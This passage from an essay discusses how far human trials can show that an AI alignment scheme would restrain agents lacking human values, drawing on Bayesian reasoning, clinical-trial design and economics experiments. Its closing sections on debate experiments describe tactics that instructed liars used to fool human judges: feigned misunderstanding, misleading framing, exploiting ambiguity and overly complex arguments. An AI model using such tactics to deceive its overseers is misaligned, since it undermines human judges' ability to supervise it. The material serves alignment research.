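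Cartwright similarly points out that Galileo could measure gravity by rolling balls down slopes, and Euler could use the result for cannonballs a century later, because the same law governed both. We could likewise learn something about a very different agent from a human trial if the scheme relied only on what people and that agent had in common. But as Cartwright notes, the measurement doesn't show that the law is shared. We need theory, or knowledge of both cases, to establish that.

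Someone who says that a scheme depends on shared values should therefore show where it does so. White's method for development projects is a reasonable model. He sets out each step between the programme and the result, then checks the assumption behind it. For the reporting rule to work, the agent has to notice a mistake, recognise that the rule covers it, and prefer reporting it to keeping quiet. An AI agent might manage the first two steps better than the trainee did, but the rule relied on her conscience for the third. If the firm also audited a random sample of invoices and dismissed anyone who had hidden an error, the man at the next desk might prefer to report too, because he wanted to keep his job. The scheme would then need an agent that had something to lose and believed the audit might catch it.

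## How much does a pass on people prove?

When people behave well under a scheme, how much more confident should a tester be that it would also restrain an agent without their values? The tester can calculate this exactly if they can put numbers on a few probabilities.

### Bayes' rule

The *odds* on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If there is a 20% chance that a scheme is robust, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising the odds when evidence comes in:

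odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it. A positive result then triples the odds that the patient is ill. If 90% of healthy people also tested positive, the ratio would be 1 and the doctor would learn nothing from a positive result, even though the test would still detect 90% of cases.

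A likelihood ratio can also compare two particular hypotheses, such as "this scheme is robust" and "this scheme is idle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio.

Often, nearly everyone would pass a human test whether or not the scheme works. Let *b* be the share of people who behave well with no scheme, and *g* the share who behave well under a good one. Under a scheme that does nothing, the share is still *b*, so a single pass favours the good scheme over the useless one by a ratio of *g/b*. Since *g* can't be more than 1, the ratio can't be more than 1/*b*.

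A pass is weak evidence when most people would behave well anyway. If 90% of them would, a pass multiplies the odds that the scheme works by at most 1.11, even for a perfect scheme. In the coin-toss experiments, where about 70% of losers admitted that they had lost, the limit would be 1.43. In the die-roll experiments, where roughly half of people were honest, it would be 2.

### One pass or one failure

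In the last section's invented example, a person passes 90% of the time under an idle scheme and 98% of the time under a value-dependent or robust one. Suppose that before the test, the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the scheme is robust, a 40% chance that it is value-dependent and a 40% chance that it is idle. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for a real scheme.

| Kind of scheme | Before the test | Chance that a person passes | Product | After one pass | After one failure |
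|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 20% | 98% | 0.196 | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| Value-dependent | 40% | 98% | 0.392 | 41.4% | 15.4% |
| Idle | 40% | 90% | 0.360 | 38.0% | 76.9% |

To find the probabilities after a pass, the tester multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a pass in that case. The three products add up to 0.948, the overall chance of a pass, and dividing 0.196 by 0.948 gives 20.7% for "robust". The chances of a failure are 2%, 2% and 10%, so the products are 0.004, 0.008 and 0.040. They add up to 0.052, and dividing 0.004 by 0.052 gives 7.7% for "robust".

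The odds form gives the same answers. If the scheme isn't robust, it is equally likely to be value-dependent or idle, so a person passes 94% of the time on average. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04, so a pass hardly changes the prior odds of 1 to 4. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.06, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 12.

A pass raises the tester's probability for "robust" from 20% to 20.7%, and a failure lowers it to 7.7%. This is fair because the tester expected a pass about 95% of the time, so the likely small gain balances the unlikely large loss. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 20% (0.948 × 20.7% + 0.052 × 7.7%).

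### A hundred volunteers

Suppose the tester now recruits 100 people and 98 of them pass. If the trials are independent, meaning that one person's result doesn't affect another's, their likelihood ratios multiply. Each pass favours a scheme with a 98% pass rate over an idle one by 0.98/0.90, and each failure counts against it by 0.02/0.10. Altogether:

(0.98/0.90)^98 × (0.02/0.10)^2 ≈ 4,211 × 0.04 ≈ 168

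The probability of "idle" falls from the original 40% to about 0.4%, so the tester can nearly rule it out. But "robust" rises only to 33%. Robust and value-dependent schemes would produce the same results on well-meaning people, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is exactly 1 in every trial. The tester began by thinking a value-dependent scheme twice as likely as a robust one, and would still think so after a million such volunteers. Even with "idle" ruled out, then, "robust" can't rise above one third.

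The one third reflects what the tester believed before meeting any volunteers. A colleague who had started with 40% for "robust" and 20% for "value-dependent" would end up at two thirds after the same 98 passes. Such disagreements usually fade as evidence accumulates, but only if the hypotheses predict different results. These two testers could run trials on volunteers for years without agreeing more closely on whether the scheme is robust.

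Even the 168 to 1 ratio against "idle" is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that 90% of these particular people would have passed anyway. If the true figure were 95%, the ratio would be only 3.4 to 1. If it were 97%, the ratio would be 1.2 to 1, and the probability of "idle" would fall only from 40% to 35%. A tester who unknowingly recruited unusually honest people could easily underestimate this figure, and a control group is the usual way to avoid that mistake.

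Volunteers' results can fail to be independent, too. The meta-analysis of shared tasks found that people lie more when their partners do, so volunteers who watch one another may behave well or badly together. A hundred colleagues from one friendly office could therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred strangers.

### One agent who does not share our values

Suppose the tester finds one subject who doesn't share our values. In the invented figures, such subjects pass 90% of the time under a robust scheme but only 20% under a value-dependent or idle one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, in favor of a robust scheme.

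The original odds on "robust" were 1 to 4. A pass by this one subject raises them to 4.5 to 4, a probability of about 53%, whereas the hundred volunteers raised it only to 33%. If the tester has already run those hundred trials, the odds are about 1 to 2, and the extra pass raises them to about 2.24 to 1, or 69%. If the subject fails instead, the ratio is 0.10/0.80, or one eighth, and the original 20% drops to 3%.

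The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a similar problem in physics. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's implied half of that if light has gravitational mass, and none if it doesn't. Two expeditions photographed stars near the Sun's edge during the eclipse of 1919 and measured deflections of 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's figure. The eclipse was useful because the theories implied different deflections. Likewise, a tester who already has a hundred ordinary volunteers learns more from a subject for whom the hypotheses imply different results than from another hundred people like the first hundred.

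Much depends on the 20%, however. An agent who doesn't care about the overseer may still behave well because it knows that someone is watching. Suppose such agents pass 80% of the time under a scheme that isn't robust. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.80, and a pass raises the probability that the scheme is robust from 20% to only 22%. To learn much, the tester has to give the subject something to gain by misbehaving and a reason to think it might get away with it. In the accounts department, that means giving the man a mistake he believes nobody else will find.

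### Would the test have caught a bad scheme?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar verdict without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result agrees with the hypothesis and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well if the hypothesis were false.

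Their example is a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't would hardly ever do so well. It would be poor evidence if the exam were so easy that nine out of ten people could get the same score without studying.

How severely a trial tests a claim depends on the claim as well as the trial and its result, so the same trial can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. In the earlier example, 98 out of 100 people passed. If the scheme were idle and the base rate were 90%, at least 98 people would pass by luck in only about one trial in 500, so the claim that the scheme improves people's behaviour has passed a severe test. The result also fits the claim that the scheme is robust, but the trial hardly tested that claim, because at least 98 people would pass in about 68% of trials whether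 the scheme was robust or value-dependent.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against non-exhaustive contrastivism, her term for treating a result as good evidence for a hypothesis because it beats one rival when others remain. Suppose we see a single white swan and compare two hypotheses, that all swans are black and that 90% of swans are white. The swan refutes the first but barely tests the second, since it is also quite compatible with 30% of swans being white. A tester would make the same mistake by announcing only that the volunteers' results favoured a robust scheme over an idle one by 168 to 1. That ratio would be correct, but the announcement would omit that a value-dependent scheme had done just as well.

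Mayo's *Severity* (2019) also holds that a claim has evidence in its favour just to the extent that it survives stringent scrutiny. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this to software that makes predictions. Its test tries to refute the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict, and should very probably catch an algorithm that doesn't. An alignment scheme needs a similar test, one that would probably expose the scheme if its good results came from the volunteers' values.

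Mayo disagrees with many Bayesians about whether it matters how a tester got a result. These Bayesians think that once the data are in, the likelihoods contain all the evidence. Mayo thinks we also have to ask how often the whole procedure would have produced an impressive result by mistake. Suppose a company tries an idle scheme on ten groups of 20 people, with a base rate of 90%, and publishes only the results of a group with a perfect record. Those results favour a scheme with a 98% pass rate over an idle one by about 5.5 to 1, even though the company had a 73% chance of finding at least one such group.

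A Bayesian who knew about the other nine groups would include them in the calculation and allow for the company's reason for choosing the tenth. The disagreement is sharpest over *Bayes factor tests*, which draw a conclusion from the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses alone. Mayo wants researchers who use these tests to report severity as well, and she says the problem of missing rivals applies to the tests, not to Bayesian inference in general. The calculation with three kinds of scheme avoids that problem for the "value-dependent" kind, which was on the list from the start, but neither a Bayesian calculation nor a severity assessment can count a rival that nobody has thought of.

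### Patients who recover anyway

Drug researchers face a practical version of this problem, because many patients get better without treatment. The US drug regulator's guideline, the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines a trial's *assay sensitivity* as its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. American, European and Japanese authorities had agreed on the guideline the year before. The European regulator's page, the EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, lists it as the version now in effect.

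The FDA says that a trial's assay sensitivity, its ability to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, can be reduced if the patients tend to improve on their own, because this leaves no room for the drug to improve them further. Volunteers who already mean well leave an alignment scheme equally little room to improve their behavior, so a small trial may miss the scheme's effect.

How much a drug trial can show depends heavily on the disease. With many infections, far more patients recover on an effective drug than without one, so even a small trial can detect the benefit. With depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, patients on a placebo (a dummy treatment) often improve substantially, and trials regularly fail to show that drugs researchers are confident in work better than the placebo. When a trial finds no benefit, therefore, the drug may be useless, or the trial may have been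 unable to detect a useful drug.

One remedy is a three-arm trial, in which some patients get the new treatment, some get a placebo and some get a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats the placebo, we know the trial can detect a working treatment. In one such trial, of the herb St John's wort for moderately severe depression, 31.9% of patients on the placebo recovered fully, compared with 23.9% on the herb and 24.8% on sertraline, a standard antidepressant. Neither treatment beat the placebo on this measure, although sertraline did on a secondary one. The researchers acknowledged that low assay sensitivity might explain their result, but noted that the herb had shown no sign of working.

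Low assay sensitivity can also make a useless treatment look good, which is closer to what happens in a false pass. In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. If the trial couldn't have revealed a difference between a working drug and a useless one, the new drug will look like the established one even if it does nothing. Researchers once concluded that the amino acid tryptophan relieved depression because 40% of patients responded to it, which they considered close to the 55% who responded to the standard drug amitriptyline. They had no placebo group, and other studies failed to show that tryptophan worked.

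Careless work in a trial tends to hide differences, so researchers who want to show a difference have a strong reason to be careful. The FDA warns that this reason can be much weaker when they hope to find no difference. Similarly, a developer who only wants to show that a new alignment scheme does as well as an old one has little reason to look for difficult volunteers.

The remedy from medicine helps less with alignment schemes. A trial that included a scheme already known to be robust could show whether the volunteers had enough room to improve for the trial to detect it, but it couldn't distinguish robust schemes from value-dependent ones. A drug trial usually enrols people with the disease the drug is meant to treat. The equivalent here would be agents who lack our values, and a trial on well-meaning volunteers includes none.

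### When people fail

A failure on people is stronger evidence than a pass, at least with these figures. When we compare a scheme with a 98% pass rate to an idle one, one failure cancels about 19 passes. If only 90 of the 100 volunteers had passed, the number we would expect without any scheme, the chance that the scheme was robust would have fallen from 20% to about one in 9,000.

This supports using the human test as a filter, as Ngo mostly does. It also depends on the table's assumption that any scheme that works on agents without our values works on people too. That assumption might fail for some schemes, such as one that compares the answers of a thousand copies of an AI system. People also get bored, forget to fill in forms and resent being checked, so a scheme might fail on them for reasons that would not apply to a machine.

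We can add a fourth kind of scheme to the calculation, one that does nothing for people but works on AI systems. Suppose the tester gives it a 10% chance, taken from the 40% for "idle". The scheme being tested now has a 30% chance of working on an AI system, made up of 20% for "robust" and 10% for the new kind. After one person fails, "robust" still falls to 7.7%, but the new kind rises to 19.2%, because people fail exactly as often under it as under an idle scheme. Together they come to 27%, so the failure has hardly reduced the chance that the scheme would work on an AI system. If only 90 of the 100 volunteers passed, that chance would still be about 25%.

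So a human trial can fail to detect a scheme that works only on machines, just as it fails to distinguish robust schemes from value-dependent ones. How much a failure should count depends on how plausible this fourth possibility was initially. If its initial probability were 1% instead of 10%, a single failure would cut the chance of success on an AI system from 21% to just under 10%.

Serious arguments support giving it more than 1%. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, Nora Belrose argues that developers who could influence an AI system only through its instructions would still be better placed than people trying to control other people, because developers can run many controlled experiments. Access to a system's internals might help too, though *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points to the huge gap between having a network's numbers and understanding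 what goes on inside it.

Even so, anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit results they have already seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the likelihoods can't rule out such hypotheses, so judgments of plausibility have to. A scheme's failure on a single clerk isn't very surprising if the scheme relied from the beginning on comparing a thousand copies. But if its proposer first mentioned the copies after the clerk had failed, the tester has good reason to put the chance nearer to 1% than 10%.

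## Which comparison groups reveal what the scheme adds?

A tester who plans ahead doesn't need the earlier record that the accounts manager lacked, because they can randomly assign people to work with or without the scheme. The two groups will then start out about equally honest, so a large difference in their behaviour must come from the scheme or from something that came with it.

### A group with no scheme

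With the invented pass rates used earlier, 90% of ordinary volunteers would pass under no scheme or an idle one, and 98% would pass under either a value-dependent or a robust scheme. Adding a no-scheme group can therefore show whether a scheme is idle, but not whether it is value-dependent or robust. Even detecting an idle scheme takes a fairly large trial, because a tester needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 98%.

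The comparison can also show that a scheme does harm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres, which they had picked at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks these centres dropped the fine, and the counting went on for another four. Late arrivals per centre per week averaged:

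| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that fined parents for it and fell slightly at the centres that didn't. Comparing the two changes suggests that the fine added about nine late arrivals a week at each centre that imposed it.

Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell why. Perhaps parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour and tried not to abuse it, until the fine made it a service they could buy. Or perhaps they had worried about what the centre might do, since their contract didn't mention lateness, and then learned from the small fine that the penalty was mild. The second explanation works even for parents who care only about their own convenience. It also explains more easily why they kept coming late after the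 fine ended, since they had already learned that the centre was lenient.

How a penalty does harm would matter for an alignment scheme. A penalty that spoils people's good will does harm only where good will exists, but one that reveals how mild the consequences of misbehaving are could have the same effect on an AI system, even if the system has no good will.

Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, doubted that the study's experiment had gone as described. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. According to Nick Brown, in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, the researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff but lost the list of names. Brown also found it odd that the number of children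 at each centre never changed in 20 weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may be the number enrolled.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which they never published in a journal. This time they recorded how late each family was, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and stayed high afterwards. This answers some of the doubts, though a replication by somebody else would be more reassuring. Another reader of the blog described an online survey with the opposite result, in which people imagining themselves as such parents said a fine would make them more punctual. But people also guessed wrongly about lost wallets, so what they say they would do is weak evidence. The day-care studies make it plausible that a small penalty can backfire,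 but they don't show how often this happens. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

### Attention without the active part

A new scheme usually comes with a meeting, some forms and attention from a manager, any of which might improve behaviour. A group with no scheme has none of these. To separate their effect from the scheme's, a tester can use a *sham scheme*, which keeps the attention and ceremony but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. In the accounts department, a sham group could attend a meeting of the same length and fill in the same number of forms, but on an unrelated topic such as stationery.

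Suppose 90% of people pass with no scheme, 96% with the sham and 98% with the real scheme. Six of the eight percentage points gained then come from the attention and two from the rule itself.

A convincing sham scheme is harder to make than a dummy pill, because staff know whether anyone has told them to report their mistakes. The tester also has to decide beforehand which part of the scheme is active, and people may disagree. If a solemn talk about honesty makes staff more honest, one person might see the talk as ceremony and another might see it as the scheme itself.

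Psychotherapy researchers have long had a similar argument. Some think patients improve because of specific techniques, such as gradually facing the things they fear. Others mostly credit *common factors* that all serious therapies share, such as a sympathetic listener, a believable explanation of the problem and the hope of getting better. *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) pooled trials that compared one genuine therapy with another. The differences in outcome clustered around zero, as expected if all the therapies work equally well.

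That result fits the common-factors view but doesn't prove it. Two therapies could work equally well through different techniques, just as two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount in different ways. To find out whether a technique matters, researchers need to compare the same therapy with and without it.

### Removing one part

Researchers call this a *component study*. Both groups see a therapist and get a recognisable treatment, so the common factors should be much the same in each, and researchers don't have to invent a sham treatment.

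*Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) pooled 27 component studies, which compare a therapy with and without one of its parts, and found no significant difference between the two versions. It concluded that patients improved because of factors common to all therapies. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) pooled 66 studies from 1980 to 2010 and analyzed those that removed a part separately from those that added one. Removing a part again made no significant difference. Adding one helped a little, but only on the problems the treatment targeted, with an effect of 0.14 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.28 at a later follow-up. An effect of 0.28 means that the average patient with the added part did better than about 61% of patients without it.

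These results don't settle the argument, partly because such small effects are hard to detect. A trial would need about 800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect size of 0.14. In *Component studies of psychological treatments of adult depression*, Cuijpers, Cristea and colleagues (2019) considered component studies the best way to identify what matters in a therapy, but judged the existing ones on depression too small and too weak to do so.

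Alignment researchers can use the same design. For example, they usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one expert. But with well-meaning volunteers, removing part of a scheme can produce misleading results.

Suppose the firm combines its reporting rule with random audits, and a tester tries the rule with and without them. The clerk and the trainee report their mistakes either way, so the audits appear to add nothing, and the tester recommends dropping them to save money. But the audits were the only reason the man at the next desk had to report an error he could otherwise have hidden. The result was correct for the volunteers, but by acting on it the firm turned a robust scheme into a value-dependent one.

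### Kindness or confusion

An experimenter can also keep the scheme the same, take away people's reasons to be kind, and see how much good behaviour is left. Economists have done this with the *public-goods game*, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a shared fund.

In the public-goods game used in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995), students played in groups of five for ten rounds, with new partners and 60 new tokens each in every round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they put in a shared fund earned half a cent for every member of the group, so contributing a token cost the player half a cent and gave the other four players two cents between them. A selfish player who understands this contributes nothing. But players in such games typically begin by contributing about half of what they have, and Andreoni wanted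 to know whether they were being kind or hadn't yet understood the game.

Forty students played the ordinary game. Another 40 were paid by rank. Each round, the top earner in each group received 95 cents and the bottom earner received 65 cents. Keeping every token was still the best strategy, but the total payout was fixed, so the group could gain nothing by cooperating, and anyone who contributed was probably confused. Another 40 students saw their ranks but kept their ordinary earnings, to check whether the information alone changed how people played.

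| | Share of tokens contributed | How often students contributed anything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary pay, with ranks shown | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Pay by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni used the right-hand column to separate the motives, taking the 25.5% as a measure of confusion. The students who saw their ranks had the same information whichever way he paid them, so he attributed the gap between 25.5% and 56.8% to kindness. The gap between 56.8% and 72.3% could be due to either kindness or confusion. He calculated the shares for each round and averaged them, which attributed at least 43% of cooperation to kindness and at least 33% to confusion. Some of the apparent confusion may have been kindness. One student who was paid by rank understood the game but gave away all his tokens in the later rounds so that others would have a chance.

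*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used a simpler comparison. Some students played in groups of four people, and others each played with three computers. The experimenters told students in the computer groups that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, so contributing could help neither the student nor any other player. These students still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% among those playing with people. Dividing 28.6 by 52.8, Houser and Kurzban attributed 54% of the contributions in the all-human groups to confusion, which leaves 46% for social motives.

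The estimate is rough because only 20 students played in human groups and 32 with computers, and the computer sessions took place later. Houser and Kurzban also note that some students may have disbelieved the instructions, wanted to save the experimenters money, or worried about looking greedy.

Confusion is a problem in human trials because a volunteer who hasn't noticed a chance to cheat looks just like one who has decided not to take it. It is most common at the beginning, when Andreoni attributed 81% of cooperation to it, compared with 14% in the tenth round. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% of tokens to 14% when the partners were computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they were people.

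Researchers disagree about how much of the usual decline in contributions comes from learning how the game works. Houser and Kurzban thought that decreasing confusion could explain all of the decline in their experiment, while Andreoni suspected that kind players gave up when others didn't return the favour. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, a comment on the earlier paper, kept some players confused by withholding what they needed to understand the game. These players' contributions also fell, by enough to account for at least 41% of the usual decline.

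In all these experiments the players had only about ten rounds to find the best strategy, and many needed several rounds to find it. Volunteers who spend a single afternoon on an unfamiliar alignment scheme may likewise pass because they haven't found the loophole. An AI system that practises on the task thousands of times is more likely to find it. A tester can reduce this problem by letting volunteers practise first or by telling them where the loophole is.

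Confusion can even look like fairness. *Data from: Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) reports that people divide into the same types when they play with computers as when they play with people, including those who contribute more when others do. Economists usually take that pattern as a sign of fairness, but computers don't benefit from being treated fairly.

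A student playing with computers still has a conscience, even though there are no other people who might benefit from it. In the die-roll experiments, many people stayed honest with no obvious victim, and a volunteer might likewise follow a reporting rule even if the invoices were invented. To learn how a scheme works on an agent without our values, the tester has to change the participants as well.

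### Crossing the scheme with the participants

A *factorial design* varies two things at once. Here the tester recruits some participants who want to cooperate with the overseer and some whose goals are opposed to the overseer's, then randomly gives the scheme to half of each. With the invented figures, subtracting the pass rate without the scheme from the pass rate with it gives:

| | Effect on cooperative participants | Effect on opposed participants |
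|---|---|---|
| Idle scheme | 90 − 90 = 0 points | 20 − 20 = 0 points |
| Value-dependent scheme | 98 − 90 = 8 points | 20 − 20 = 0 points |
| Robust scheme | 98 − 90 = 8 points | 90 − 20 = 70 points |

The effect on cooperative participants identifies the idle scheme, and the effect on opposed participants separates the other two.

The tester needs a comparison group of opposed participants who get no scheme, because such people may behave well anyway if they think someone is watching. If 85% of that group passes, a 90% pass rate under the scheme is an improvement of only five percentage points.

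Opposed participants may be hard to find, but the tester needs far fewer of them. Ten with the scheme and ten without would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 90%. Detecting the eight-point improvement among cooperative volunteers took about 140 in each group. Testing a weaker scheme would take more people, but a tester with a limited budget should still spend much of it on opposed participants.

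The same design could help explain the day-care results. If the fine reduced parents' good will, it should have affected considerate parents most, because they had the most to lose. If parents mainly learned from the fine that lateness was cheap, selfish parents should have responded too. In the 2005 study, lateness rose most among families who had already been late most often, which is slight evidence against the first explanation. But those families may have had the most use for the extra time, and nobody measured how considerate anyone was.

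The tester can assign the scheme at random, but not a participant's character. People who oppose the overseer may also be younger, more impatient or worse at following instructions than the cooperative volunteers. If a scheme works on one group and not the other, any of these differences could be the reason. The tester could avoid this by recruiting ordinary volunteers and choosing at random which of them to instruct, or pay, to work against the overseer. The two groups would then be alike in age, skill and patience, but also in conscience, which the tester wanted to vary.

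## What happens when experimenters tell people to deceive?

Experimenters can't choose a volunteer's values, but they can tell the volunteer to deceive or defeat the overseer, and they often pay them to do it. We call such a participant an *instructed adversary*. Researchers who study debate have used instructed adversaries since about 2019. When a judge succeeds against one, the success can't simply be due to the participant's honesty.

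### Putting people in the place of AI debaters

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards them only for winning. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska system has no answer. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but the reward for winning gave the Alaska system an incentive to mention it.

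Debate rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives refutation, so that systems trained to win will learn to tell the truth. As when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, neither side has to be fair-minded, but debate does need a good enough judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help able judges overcome their biases but let debaters exploit weak judges, and nobody knew which kind of judge most people were.

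AI systems in 2019 could not argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both the AI debaters and the judge. One debater would defend the right answer and the other would lie. Without using any machine learning, social scientists could test whether people were good enough judges before AI systems were able to debate.

### How honesty can win for the wrong reasons

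Irving and Askell asked whether the *winning* debate strategy is honest, rather than whether honest people usually win, because an AI system trained on thousands of debates would find whatever strategy wins. If the experimenters picked debaters at random, the honest side might win only because the liars were unskilled. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against one another and keeping those who won most often, though a better way of lying might still exist that nobody had found.

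Deception is harder to test with experts. A judge learns most from a debate between people who know much more than the judge does, but Irving and Askell noted that experts outside fields such as law, politics and philosophy may have practised only telling the truth. Such experts can agree to lie and still do it badly, so default alignment can help the judge even when the experimenter has told them to ignore it.

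The false answer also has to be plausible. If the judge already knows the truth, or if nobody could make a decent case for the false answer, the honest side will win however poor the judge is. The trial must also avoid *tells*, human signs of lying such as a change of voice, a glance away or a long pause, because an AI system might show none of them.

Irving and Askell built a small game that shows how much a tell can matter. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can draw rectangles and describe what is inside, truthfully or not, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that can't be a lie. In one game, the honest debater marked a dog's floppy ear, and the liar called part of it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater then pointed to a patch that should have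 been part of the cat's head but contained brick. An honest player can force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel can settle the debate.

In informal play, the honest side usually won. But a judge could also ignore the argument and ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player can read them off, while the liar has to invent details that fit together, which most people can't do quickly. The judge would be right for a reason unrelated to debate, and the trick would fail against an AI system that could list true and invented details equally fast. This resembles a false pass, except that the success depends on a human limitation rather than human good will.

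Showing judges only a finished transcript can remove tells such as hesitation. Irving and Askell tried this with a question from theoretical computer science, and the liar won. A layperson who had sat in on the debate also chose the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let one judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to other judges. Questions let an honest expert correct a misunderstanding, but they also give a liar more chances to hesitate.

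### What the liars found at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates about tricky physics problems. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

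At first the debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters. This format failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Liars pretended not to understand awkward questions, or answered them with questions of their own. A liar who spoke first could also frame the problem misleadingly and then support that framing with statements that were each true. The honest debater was left attacking the liar's framing and never got to present a better one.

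The team responded by dividing the debate into structured rounds. Both debaters now had to state their answers and supporting claims at the same time, then object to each other's. The next round dealt with just one disputed claim, and each later round with a smaller part of it, until the judge had only a narrow point to decide.

The liars then turned to ambiguity. Suppose a liar wants to prove that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar says that there are three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is defensible if "between" includes both ends, but together they count 5 twice. If the honest debater challenges the addition, the liar can say that one of the ranges leaves out the 5. If the honest debater then challenges that range, the liar can say that it includes the 5 after all. In the physics debates, a phrase such as "the displacement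 due to the iceberg" had so many reasonable meanings that nobody could sort them out in the 250 characters available.

To stop this, the team added a form of cross-examination. With AI debaters, an honest system could question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since. If the copy defines "between" differently, the judge sees the contradiction, and if it gives the same definition, the dishonest debater can't change it later. People can't be copied, so the team approximated this, for example by having debaters work in pairs.

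One remaining problem was that a liar could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knew it contained a mistake but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument nobody could fault counted as correct.

These trials were most informative when the scheme failed. If a part-time human liar can beat a set of rules, a system trained to win presumably could too, even if the human lied only because they were told to. When the liars lose, we learn only that these particular liars didn't find a way to win. Like human tests generally, instructed adversaries are therefore very useful for filtering out bad schemes, but they are much less useful for certifying good ones.

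### Judging one step at a time

Ought, a research non-profit, was meanwhile testing a related idea called *factored evaluation*, in which many people each check a small part of an argument and nobody sees the whole. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to work out what a reviewer thought of a music album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one of them was trying to trick the judge while the other was honest. Neither could misquote the review, and the judge could ask six questions. Each question became a new contest, in which a new judge had to choose between the experts' answers.

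These games grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants completing 195 pieces of work on 42 questions, and still produced no answer. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good ways to question the experts as they played, but they mostly didn't, and Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, which let a malicious expert win, so it began giving the same question to several people.

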